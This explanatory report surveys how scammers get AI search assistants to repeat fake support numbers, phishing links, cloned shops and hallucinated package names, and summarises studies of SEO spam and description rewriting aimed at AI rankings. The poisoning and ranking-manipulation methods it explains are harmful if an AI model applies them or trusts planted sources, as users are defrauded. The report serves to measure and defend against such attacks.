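Scammers publish false customer-service numbers on pages that AI search engines are likely to retrieve. Unlike in the shared-chat attacks, the assistant itself then gives the bad answer, a false number for someone trying to reach an airline or a bank.

In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described a campaign of this kind aimed at airline customers. Its researchers asked an assistant (Perplexity, according to iDrop News' *FBI Says 'Take a Beat'*) for the official Emirates reservations number. The assistant gave them the number of a scam call centre and labelled it official. When asked about booking a British Airways flight, it gave the same number and described it as "commonly used". Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, gave several false numbers for Emirates and step-by-step booking instructions.

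The scammers had uploaded documents to compromised government and university websites. They had also put airline names and the false numbers in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews, which anyone can write. The attack needed no jailbreak or hidden instruction, and Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead researcher, says the assistant "does exactly what it was designed to do".

In several other tests, the assistants gave an airline's correct details even though they drew on pages that contained scam numbers. Deng expects more of those pages to influence answers eventually.

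Gizmodo tried a few such questions after Aurascape published its report and got no false numbers. Perplexity gave no number for Emirates, even when pressed, and referred the reporter to the airline's website.

### Earlier reports

Other companies had described similar campaigns months before Aurascape reported what it believes is the first real-world case. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), published in July, describes PDFs with false numbers on government and university sites, backed up by matching text on public forums such as Goodreads. Woodard's *Engine Fault* (2025), published in October, describes more than 150 fake support pages that impersonated 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa.

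The scam is older than AI search. Graphika, which investigates online deception, reports in *Dial F for Fraud* that an AI Overview listed a scammer's number as a contact for Apple Pay. Graphika had been tracking that number in nearly identical scams since at least November 2016. The scammers were targeting people who wanted to report a fraud, so some callers may already have been defrauded.

The best-documented victim is Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas and needed a shuttle to a cruise ship. He searched Google for Royal Caribbean's support line and called the number that an AI Overview highlighted, according to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025). The person who answered knew the prices and pickup points of shuttles in Venice and explained the fees persuasively. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two bogus charges appeared the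 next day, so he cancelled the card and got them reversed. The Post then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess.

### Dark Sourcery

In September 2026, Vigilance Security published research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz on a much broader campaign, which it named Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands, including airlines (Delta, Lufthansa, United, Emirates and Qatar Airways), travel platforms (Airbnb and TripAdvisor) and banks (Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo). ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews repeated false contact details. Globes attributes the attacks to "hacker groups", so Dark Sourcery may be a method that many scammers use rather than a single operation.

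NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers built a system that checked the three products' answers to English-language questions and the sources behind them. It recorded an attack only when an answer both contained a wrong phone number, email address or link and relied on a source that someone had apparently created to mislead. The second condition matters because models also give out wrong numbers that nobody planted.

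The researchers found tens of thousands of malicious pages. Many were on sites with good reputations, including government and university sites, Medium, GitHub Pages and Instagram.

The figure of 374 is a count of brands and doesn't show how often customers saw a false number. The researchers told NEWSru.co.il that most of their results were statistical, because the same question produced the false details on some attempts but not others. Neither news account gives a rate.

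Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to do what they want, such as changing a flight. Some centres charge far more than the official price, while others steal login details or money. A customer who pays too much for a real flight change may never discover the fraud, and would then be missing from any count of victims.

### Why a planted number gets through

When a company publishes no support number, a scammer's page has little competition in search results. Swiggy, an Indian food-delivery company, says it has no customer phone line, but when Tech Edition (2025) searched for one in Google's AI Mode, the answer listed numbers. Amy Nofziger of AARP, an American organisation for older people, told Scripps News that people also run into fake numbers when they try to reach companies such as Facebook, which offers no way to speak to a live person.

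Royal Caribbean has a support line and says the number is in its app, but Rivlin looked there first and couldn't find it. Emirates lists its contact details on its website. The planted pages in these cases must therefore have competed with genuine ones, so a shortage of genuine pages can't be the whole explanation.

Repeating a fake number across sites probably helps it appear in AI answers. The Post says Google's systems look for signs that information is credible, and may suggest a scammer's number if enough sites present it as true. ZeroFox concluded that matching text on several sites made the false number seem credible to the model. A number that appears in a university's PDF, a video description and a review seems to have three independent sources, although one scammer may have written all of them. Planted Reddit comments exploit the same weakness.

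An AI answer can also remove clues by giving only a phone number. In a list of search results, an airline support guide looks odd on a university's website, and the airline's own site may be just above it. Graphika adds that the AI Overview it studied placed the scam number among legitimate advice, which may make people less suspicious of it.

A phone number is also harder to judge than a link because it contains no domain name to inspect. Once the victim dials, the fraud takes place over the phone, where browser warnings and malware scanners don't work. Because the victim placed the call, a request for card details seems normal.

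Many callers are also in a hurry. Nofziger told AARP, "When you're looking up a customer service phone number, something has usually gone wrong". The Dark Sourcery pages dealt with cancelled flights, refunds and locked bank accounts.

### Asking an assistant to check

In 2024, a man searched Google for Facebook's support line and found a number that looked suspicious. He pasted it into Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook Messenger, and asked whether it was a Facebook help line. Meta AI replied that it was, and that Meta listed it as a support contact. The number belonged to a scammer, who used the common trick of asking callers to download an app, supposedly so that he could help them.

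Willison (2024), in *Man caught in scam*, calls Meta AI's reply "a total hallucination". If so, nobody had planted anything for the assistant to find, unlike in the later campaigns. The scammer needed only a listing in ordinary search results, and the assistant reassured the victim by accident. Willison, a software developer, argues that disclaimers can't prevent this kind of misunderstanding. The mistake was easy to make, since people might expect a chatbot inside a Facebook product to know Facebook's phone number.

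Google's AI has made a similar mistake with email. *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, from the New Zealand consumer group Consumer NZ, describes how the feature wrongly identified a message as legitimate when the sender was trying to defraud the writer's partner. Google replied that most AI Overviews are accurate and that people "can easily visit links to learn more". Pew's browsing records suggest that people rarely visit those links.

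### Victims and losses

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who lost money this way. Neither news account of Dark Sourcery gives the total losses or the number of victims, and Aurascape's announcement doesn't name anyone who was defrauded.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Aurascape, for example, advises organisations to monitor which AI tools their employees use and sells software for doing so, though the Post independently found the same kind of answer. Security companies look for successful attacks and publish the ones they find, so their reports are better evidence that the scam works than of how common it is.

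The larger figures don't show how many victims got a fake number from an AI answer. GB News' *Millions tricked into calling fake customer service numbers, Virgin Media O2 reveals* reports research by a British phone company, but its "millions" include people who found the number through an ordinary search. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) ranks tech and customer-support fraud third by losses among types of internet crime in 2025, but that category is also too broad to isolate these victims.

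Individual losses are hard to attribute for the same reason. Tech Edition mentions a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for a Swiggy call centre, but doesn't say that AI supplied the number. Ovide (2024) describes a man who lost $100,000 after using an ordinary Google listing to call what he thought was the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested several AI products but doesn't show how many of the wrong numbers were planted. Some may have been out of date or the models' own errors. In the test, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode supplied a number 99% of the time and ChatGPT 97%, so Perplexity's refusal to give Gizmodo one was unusual.

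### What the companies replied

Google told the Post in 2025 that AI Overviews direct people to official contact details for common searches, and that it was working on "rarer queries like these". Google said it had also "taken action" on several examples the newspaper sent. It later told WIRED, in a statement quoted by Moneywise, that its anti-spam protections were "highly effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews".

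OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages behind the false cruise number seemed to be gone, but that ChatGPT can take time to update after a site removes abusive content. Globes reports a related problem in Dark Sourcery, where the assistants kept using archived copies of deleted pages.

When the Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings, neither company accepted them as a security flaw. According to Globes, Google classed misleading AI answers as "out of scope" for the programme that pays people for finding vulnerabilities. But *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reported in May that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses.

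OpenAI closed the report because the results were "not reproducible", since answers vary from one query to the next. Reproducibility is a poor test for this problem, though it suits ordinary software bugs, which usually recur under the same conditions. To use invented figures, if a false number appears in 2% of the answers to one question, a tester who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). If 10,000 customers ask the same question, about 200 will see it. For the same reason, Gizmodo's few clean results are weak evidence that anyone had fixed the problem.

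The researchers also contacted some of the impersonated companies. Most replied that nobody had breached their systems, so they were not responsible for the problem and could not fix it.

Lily Ray of the marketing firm Amsive told the Post that Google should stop showing AI Overviews when people search for a business's phone number. She and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst at the research company Near Media, also said Google should take such numbers only from its databases of vetted business information. This would remove most of the benefit of planting a number on someone else's website, as long as the databases stay accurate.

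### Official advice

American agencies mostly offer general advice about support numbers. The FTC (2025), the US consumer-protection agency, warns people not to assume that a number they find through a search is genuine. It suggests typing in the company's web address or calling the number on a bill. The FCC (2026), which regulates telephone services, tells people who get a suspicious call from someone claiming to be from a bank to hang up and use the number on their statement or card. AARP passes on the FTC's recommendation that travellers log in to their airline account.

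The FBI campaign described in the iDrop News article only urges people to slow down and verify numbers. The article's warning about AI comes from Aurascape, although the headline suggests that the FBI has warned against AI search. IC3 does tell people to type its own web address instead of searching for it, and to avoid sponsored results if they do search.

The FTC recommends scrolling past the ads to the unpaid results to find a company's real contact details. This helps against scammers who buy ads, but it works poorly here because the false airline and payment-app numbers were in unpaid results, some of them on government websites.

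## Phishing sites and invented addresses in AI answers

Phishing sites imitate a bank, shop or other trusted service to collect passwords and card details. An AI assistant can send people to one by retrieving a page that a criminal already runs, or by inventing a plausible address that nobody owns, which a criminal can then register. The security company Netcraft studied invented addresses in 2025, and in June 2026 it studied phishing pages that assistants retrieve.

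### Netcraft's two studies

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* tested models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family by asking them where to log in to 50 brands in industries such as finance, retail and utilities. The questions were simple, and one was from an imaginary user who had lost a bookmark. The models gave 131 hostnames (the part of a web address that names the site) on 97 domains. The right brand owned 64 of the domains, and unrelated businesses owned 5. The other 28 were unregistered, inactive or parked (registered but left empty). In total, the brands didn't control 33 of the 97 domains, or 34%.

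Netcraft's figures don't support its conclusion that asking a chatbot where to log in could send more than one in three users to a site the brand doesn't own, because they count each domain once, however often the models gave it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about one bank, gives the correct address 95 times and invents a different wrong one each of the other five times. Five of the six domains it gave are wrong, but only 5% of its answers are.

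Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) put similar questions to four products that search the web. The 2,905 responses contained 20,706 links. Of these links, 0.28% (about 58) were malicious, and they appeared in 1.7% of the responses (about 49).

The second percentage is higher because responses contained about seven links on average, and a response counts if it has even one bad link. If bad links were spread at random, about 2% of responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.9972⁷ ≈ 0.02). The actual figure is slightly lower because some responses contained more than one.

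It is harder to compare 2025 with 2026:

| | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4.1 models without web search | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity |
| Brands | 50, including smaller banks | Several of the world's largest banks and retailers |
| What counted as bad | Any domain the brand didn't control | Malicious links only |
| Result | 33 of 97 domains (34%) | About 49 of 2,905 responses (1.7%) |

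The 34% and 1.7% figures are based on different definitions, so the drop doesn't show that AI answers became safer. None of the 97 domains in the 2025 breakdown was a working phishing site, so the 2025 result would have been zero under the 2026 definition. Netcraft doesn't report how many of the 2026 links led to inactive sites or unrelated businesses.

The source of the bad addresses did change. A model without web search composes an address from patterns in its training data. Netcraft found more errors for credit unions and regional banks, which that data probably covers less well. A search engine mostly supplies addresses of pages that exist, but criminals run some of those pages, so they don't have to guess which address a model will invent.

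In one 2026 test, a researcher asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department-store chain, and was directed to a fake shop. In another, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a fake login page for Wells Fargo, an American bank. The page's domain misspelt the bank's name, which a careful reader could have noticed.

Perplexity had made the same kind of mistake with the same bank in 2025, when it put a fake login page, built with Google's free website tool, above the real one. Netcraft described this case alongside its first study but didn't count it in the 34%. Retrieval of live phishing pages was therefore already a problem in 2025, and part of the apparent shift comes from Netcraft testing search products in its second study.

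Netcraft, which sells a service for finding and removing fake sites, attributes the 2026 results to generative engine optimisation. It cites the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which AI search engines stopped nearly all conventional search spam but did worse against text written for AI search. However, a phishing page may appear in an answer because it matched the question, so its presence doesn't show that its maker wrote it for AI search.

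### An earlier academic measurement

In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven AI search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok. They collected malicious sites from three public threat databases, removed those that were offline or unsuitable, and sampled 100 of the rest. GPT-4o extracted five keywords from each site and turned them into an ordinary question. The researchers entered the keywords and the question separately into each product and labelled the links by hand.

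They classified malicious links by where the links appeared. A link in the answer itself, without a warning, was the most dangerous because a single click would open the malicious site. A link in the longer list of sources was less dangerous because the user had to open the list first. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT search* describes an example of each that Kaspersky found. A phishing link for a cryptocurrency game appeared in the body of ChatGPT's answer, and one for a cryptocurrency exchange appeared in the panel beside it.

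In Luo and colleagues' test, 47% of responses contained a malicious link somewhere, and 34% cited harmful content directly in the answer. These rates are far above Netcraft's 1.7% because every question came from the text of a known malicious site. They indicate how well a product handles a malicious page that closely matches the question, but not how often people encounter such pages.

The products also differed in how they handled the malicious pages they retrieved. With keyword searches, ChatGPT retrieved about three malicious links per query but included only 13% of them in its answers. Perplexity's paid version included 71% of those it retrieved. Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, included 68%, mostly with a warning.

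Google and Bing did worse than any of the AI products in a further test of 40 queries. Luo and colleagues expected this, because criminals optimise most malicious pages for ordinary search engines. The comparison may also have favoured the AI products, because the researchers had already reported the malicious links from their earlier tests to the AI companies, which had begun to respond.

The researchers then built two websites about an invented subject. The first served as the official site. About three weeks later they published the second, which contradicted some facts on the first, and falsely presented it as the official site. They asked Perplexity about the subject using eight different underlying models. Every time, its answer treated the imitation as authentic and warned users about the original.

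Neither test site had a history or support from other websites, so the engine had little evidence beyond the two sites' own claims. The result therefore doesn't show that a new page could displace a large bank's website as easily. A new, obscure or defunct brand is closer to the test conditions.

### Fake shops

Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, is one such brand. It went into administration in January 2026 and became part of the clothing company Next, which left it without its own official website. In June, the British scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to cloned Russell & Bromley shops. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took people's payment details and delivered nothing. Shoppers were still looking for the brand, but there was no official site to compete with the fakes,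 just as there is no genuine number to find when a company doesn't publish one for support.

But ChatGPT also linked to clones of Dunelm, a home-furnishings chain that does have a website.

Ask Silver and National Trading Standards, a British consumer-protection body, say in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* that AI recommendations bring the clones "hundreds of visitors per day". They don't say how they measured this, how many questions ChatGPT was asked, how often a clone appeared or how many people lost money.

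They also suggest that criminals planted documents in the models' training data. The research they cite shows that a small number of documents can create a hidden weakness in a model, but not that anyone did so here. Ordinary web search is a simpler explanation, especially for shops that exploited a company's collapse a few months earlier.

In a larger test in November, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether those brands shipped abroad and which regional websites they had. Antipov (2026) gives the sample as 6,795 answers in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57%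 recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away.

Podqi's rates are higher than Netcraft's partly because Podqi counted shops selling knockoffs as well as impersonators. It also asked about smaller brands, which produced more bad results, and about regional websites, where a shopper might accept an unfamiliar address. Perplexity did worst in both companies' tests, which is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that it cited most of the malicious pages it retrieved.

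Test questions may not resemble what people really ask. The security company ESET instead analysed 30 days of ChatGPT outputs from its worldwide monitoring. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026), a press release from September, reports links to fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages. ESET says that ChatGPT "routinely" directs people to unsafe sites, but it doesn't give the number of bad links or the number of outputs it examined, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

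ESET's count also combined addresses on its blocklist, links to "potentially unwanted" programs (which can be a nuisance without being malware), and malicious scripts that ChatGPT produced or mentioned. A programmer who asks ChatGPT to explain malware might add to the count without being in any danger. In the release, ESET doesn't report how many people clicked a link or lost anything. ESET has a commercial interest in the subject, since it makes a secure browser that scans chatbot prompts and answers.

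### Criminals who register invented addresses

Netcraft expects attackers to concentrate on getting their pages into AI search results instead of registering addresses that models invent, but the second method is still in use. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a much larger search for invented addresses.

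The researchers sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two models and collected 2.1 million web addresses. They confirmed that 13,229 of these, about 0.6%, were malicious. They also found roughly 250,000 invented domains that were still unregistered. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because the prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. The study also covered only small, inexpensive models from 2025.

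Unit 42 then watched the invented domains that seemed most useful to criminals. Several were registered 18 to 51 days after the system had flagged them. One attacker used a phishing kit, a ready-made set of fake pages, on a domain that Unit 42 had predicted 23 days earlier. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) mentions domains that resembled those of a national postal service and a bank.

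The two models came out before the registrations, so they hadn't learned these addresses from the criminals' sites. Unit 42 infers that criminals are now exploiting addresses that models invent. That may be right, but a successful prediction doesn't prove it. A criminal who has never used a model could think of the same address, and people have long registered domains that look like a bank's. To show that this attack works, someone would have to find visitors who arrived because an AI gave them the address.

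The method has an advantage for criminals because many security filters rate domains by their history, and a newly registered domain has none. A filter may therefore let the first visitors through, whether they came from an AI answer or an email.

### Invented software packages

The same weakness affects programmers when a model invents the name of a software package. A package is code that a programmer can install with one command from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews a new publisher's first upload. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can create one under that name and put malware in it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting"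 for this attack.

The main early measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

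An attacker needs a model to repeat its mistake, and models often do. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* cites a finding that 58% of invented library names came up more than once in ten runs.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. DeepSeek's rate was 4.8%, so the earlier gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among these five. But the lowest rate was no better than the 3.59% achieved by the best model in the earlier study.

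These percentages depend on careful counting. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after a recheck in November, mainly because earlier versions had counted some correct code as invented. In Python, the name used to load a package can differ from its name in the registry. The models also worked without web search, which can help them avoid inventing packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small.

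All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. An attacker can't register some of those names, because the registries block them or reserve them for an organisation.

A programmer can check that a package exists before installing it, but that check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), small models running on a user's own computer invented package names, and half of those names were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

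### Whether attacks have followed

The best evidence on how often people register invented names also comes from Churilov, who checked 2,282 of them about six months after the models produced them. Someone had registered 25, or about 1%. One of these had contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third said it was only reserving the name. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

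Churilov had published the list of 104 names by mistake, and it stayed online for six months. Only one of the names was registered in that time, about the same proportion as among unpublished names. This rules out a rush to register the published names, but the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect of publication.

People and programs try to install packages that models have invented. Aikido, a security company, describes a test in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under an invented name. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the installation command into its public instructions. In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen found another invented name in instructions that AI agents had spread to 237 code repositories. Agents were still trying to install it every day, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting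 Attacks* (2026), and Eriksen registered it before an attacker could.

Xygeni also cites a package that did contain malware, under a name that models give in place of a genuine one. The package still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had put it on a security hold, which normally replaces the contents with a harmless placeholder. The downloads show continuing demand for the wrong name but probably caused few new infections, although Xygeni takes them as a sign that such an attack can keep drawing victims.

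Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, describes a closer call at the software company Softjourn. An AI coding agent recommended a package whose name it had invented, and an attacker had already published malware under that name. Softjourn requires its staff to check such recommendations by hand, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The title's "one in five" comes from the 2025 study's average across all its models, which is several times the rate Churilov found in newer ones.

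In the largest reported campaign, attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours in August 2026. The packages installed one program for remote control and another for stealing data. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, links them to AI because their names resemble package names that models hallucinate. A plausible name can also deceive someone searching the registry without AI, so the resemblance doesn't show how victims found the packages.

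Attackers have therefore put malware under package names that models suggest, and at least one engineer nearly installed it. None of these accounts identifies a person or company that suffered losses because an AI invented a package. Luo and colleagues do document a loss from a fake site that an AI search engine retrieved. In November 2024, a developer used code from ChatGPT's search feature that sent the developer's private key to a fake service for the cryptocurrency Solana, and thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

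The danger is greater with agents that can install software without asking. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers have already used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

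## Search spam tested against AI search engines

A fake shop or scam phone number can reach AI search users only if the search engine retrieves the page it is on. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested whether black-hat SEO that already works on Google also works on AI search engines, and found that these engines stopped nearly all of it. Pages tailored to AI search did better, but that test was too artificial to show how they would do on the open web.

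### Pages that had already fooled Google

The researchers started with 11,800 search terms. About a fifth were words connected with illegal goods or services, and the rest were popular searches from Google Trends. They entered each term into Google, saved the top 50 results and ran programs that look for five kinds of spam: link farms, cloaking, keyword stuffing (filling a page with popular search terms), redirection (forwarding visitors from a reputable site to a different one) and semantic confusion (mixing illicit promotions into legitimate text).

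This produced 1,602 pairs, each with a search term and a spam site that Google had returned for it. Chen and colleagues kept 200 pairs for each kind of spam and named the set of 1,000 SEO-Bench. Every site in it had ranked in Google's top 50, but that is a weak measure of success because few people scroll that far. Some sites may also have been included by mistake. When the researchers checked their detection programs by hand, about 11% of the sites flagged as spam did not fit the label.

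They then ran each search term three times on nine of the ten products they had surveyed: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source systems. They left out Google's AI Overviews, which didn't appear reliably enough to test. An attack succeeded if the answer included the spam site among its references.

### How the blocking adds up to 99.78%

| Phase | What counts as a block | Share blocked | Left of 1,000 attacks |
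|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The product doesn't search | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | The search doesn't return the spam site | 98.2% | about 15 |
| Summarising | The answer doesn't cite the site | 85.2% | about 2 |

Each percentage applies only to the attacks that reached that phase, so the shares that got through have to be multiplied:

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) = 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022

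The products blocked about 99.78% of attacks, most of them during retrieval. Without the understanding phase, they would still have blocked 99.73%.

Much of the protection may be accidental, because AI search engines usually reword a question before searching and spam often depends on the exact wording. When the researchers sent the reworded queries back to Google, about 98% of them no longer returned the spam site, even though Google had not become any better at recognising spam.

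The choice of sites also favours the AI products. SEO-Bench contains only pages that had fooled Google, so Google would score zero on it by design. The researchers didn't collect a matching set of pages that fool AI search engines but not Google. They did separately count illicit sites of any kind in the answers to illegal search terms. Although ChatGPT cited none of the 1,000 SEO-Bench sites, 2% of its references in those answers led to illicit sites. A program classified the sites, so some of those may be false alarms. Still, the 99.78% figure measures how often AI search engines avoided repeating particular mistakes of Google's, which is narrower than the share of all spam they stop.

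Success rates also varied widely between products. The published percentages imply about 25 successful attacks among the 9,000 combinations of site and product. Komo accounts for about 16 of them and Perplexity for six. Komo was weakest against semantic confusion, which succeeded in about 4.5% of attempts.

ChatGPT's perfect score is partly a result of not searching. It ran no web search for 75.8% of the terms, and the researchers counted each of these as a block. It refused about three in ten of these terms on safety grounds and treated the rest as statements rather than search queries. Not searching keeps spam out of the answer, but these cases give little evidence of how ChatGPT would handle a spam page once it searched.

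The tests also used older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, and current products may behave differently. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), an October study of newer AI search engines, found that they write new queries for every answer and cite mostly from the top of their own ranking, which differs from Google's and Bing's. The study didn't test spam, but its findings suggest that pages tuned to Google's ranking should still do poorly in AI search engines.

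### Pages shaped for AI search

In the second half of the study, Chen and colleagues built 450 websites, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. Fifty were plain and served as the baseline. Another 50 used semantic confusion, the most successful conventional trick. The remaining 350 used seven techniques aimed at AI search, with 50 sites for each. The researchers asked each AI search engine for recommendations ten times.

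The two best techniques reportedly doubled the manipulation rate. But the figures are each group's share of the test sites that turned up, so they don't show how likely any one site was to appear. There were nine groups of equal size, so each would get about 11% if the technique made no difference. The table compares the plain sites with those using the technique that did best overall.

| Share of the test sites retrieved | Plain sites | Best technique |
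|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7% | 28% |
| Komo | 8% | 30% |
| Open WebUI | 9% | 29% |
| Khoj | 12% | 17% |
| Storm | 14% | 10% |
| Perplexica | 20% | 46% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 65% |

The plain sites' share averaged 10%, and the best technique's averaged 32%. That technique's share was more than double the plain sites' in five products, slightly higher in Khoj and lower in Storm. Semantic confusion, which is designed to fool Google, never beat the plain sites in retrieval and usually did worse.

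Fewer test sites reached the final answers. Perplexity's percentages for final answers are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests they are based on only eight appearances. Open WebUI cited no test sites.

To keep the fake brands out of real people's searches, the researchers told each product to search only their own domain, so the test sites competed with one another and never with an established shop. ChatGPT and Gemini wouldn't open the test sites at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a page written for AI search can displace a real bank's website, and it lends only weak support to Netcraft's explanation of its 2026 results.

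### What a rewritten description can gain

After the system retrieves several products, the model still has to rank them. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far a seller can influence that ranking by changing only its own description. They gave a model a request and a list of seven to ten items, mostly products, and asked it to rank them. Then they edited one description and repeated the ranking. They shuffled the list into ten orders, because models tend to favour certain positions, and took the median rank. They repeated the test for each of the 729 items, editing one item's description at a time.

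Their measure of success is:

gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

A move from last place to first scores 1. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is worth nine-tenths of a place.

The study compared 15 methods. Three attacks calculated text from the ranking model's internal weights. Two others had a second model write text to add to the description, and one of these tried many versions on the ranking system and kept the best. The other ten methods were "white-hat" rewriting, in which a model rewrites the whole description in a given style without access to the ranking system. The table shows some of the results on the main test model, Llama-3.1-8B, with gains converted to places in a list of ten.

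| Edit | Average gain | Moved up to first | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, written by Llama | 1.6 places | 24% | 60% |
| Trial and error, written by Qwen | 1.6 places | 22% | 22% |
| White-hat, general improvement | 1.1 places | 22% | 31% |
| White-hat, most often flagged style | 0.9 places | 15% | 76% |
| White-hat, authoritative style | 0.7 places | 9% | 10% |
| StealthRank, calculated from weights | 0.3 places | 10% | 100% |

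The average gains were modest, but almost a quarter of the items edited by trial and error moved to first place. General rewriting did nearly as well, and the difference in average gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A seller may therefore gain about as much from a good copywriter as from an attack, although four of the ten white-hat styles achieved almost nothing.

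These results come from small, older models. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, and no method moved a description up a full place in its ranking. The researchers also edited one description at a time and left its competitors unchanged. If every seller edited their descriptions this way, they couldn't all move up.

Gains from different studies are hard to compare because the scoring method affects them. For the same set of texts, Nimase and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.25 with the original attack's own scoring program but 0.05 with their shared method.

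### Telling manipulation from improvement

The detector in the table is another language model, which judges whether a description contains material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. It scored a randomly chosen description edited by trial and error with Llama higher than a randomly chosen original 95% of the time.

A working filter has to classify one description at a time, which is harder. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. At that threshold, it caught 60% of the trial-and-error edits written by Llama and only 22% of those written by Qwen, but it also flagged 76% of the texts in one white-hat style. The detector is evidently better at detecting edits than at distinguishing attacks from attempts to improve the text.

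Even a 6% false positive rate can be too high when manipulation is rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 ordinary descriptions and 100 manipulated ones. The filter would flag 600 ordinary descriptions and between 22 and 60 manipulated ones, so a reviewer would have to read at least ten ordinary descriptions for every manipulated one.

Adding a filter for promotional words helped. Together, the two filters cut the gain from Qwen's edits by more than half and removed nearly all the gain from general white-hat rewriting, but they also flagged about 10% of the original descriptions. A threshold that works for one catalogue can fail on another. When the researchers set a threshold on four collections, aiming for 5% false alarms, it flagged 43% of the original descriptions in the fifth. None of the attacks in the benchmark tried to evade the detector, so an attacker who did might do better.

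### Questions with few sources

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website about the tech journalists who were best at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also made up some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for them during their conversation, and Google's AI Overview described two of them.

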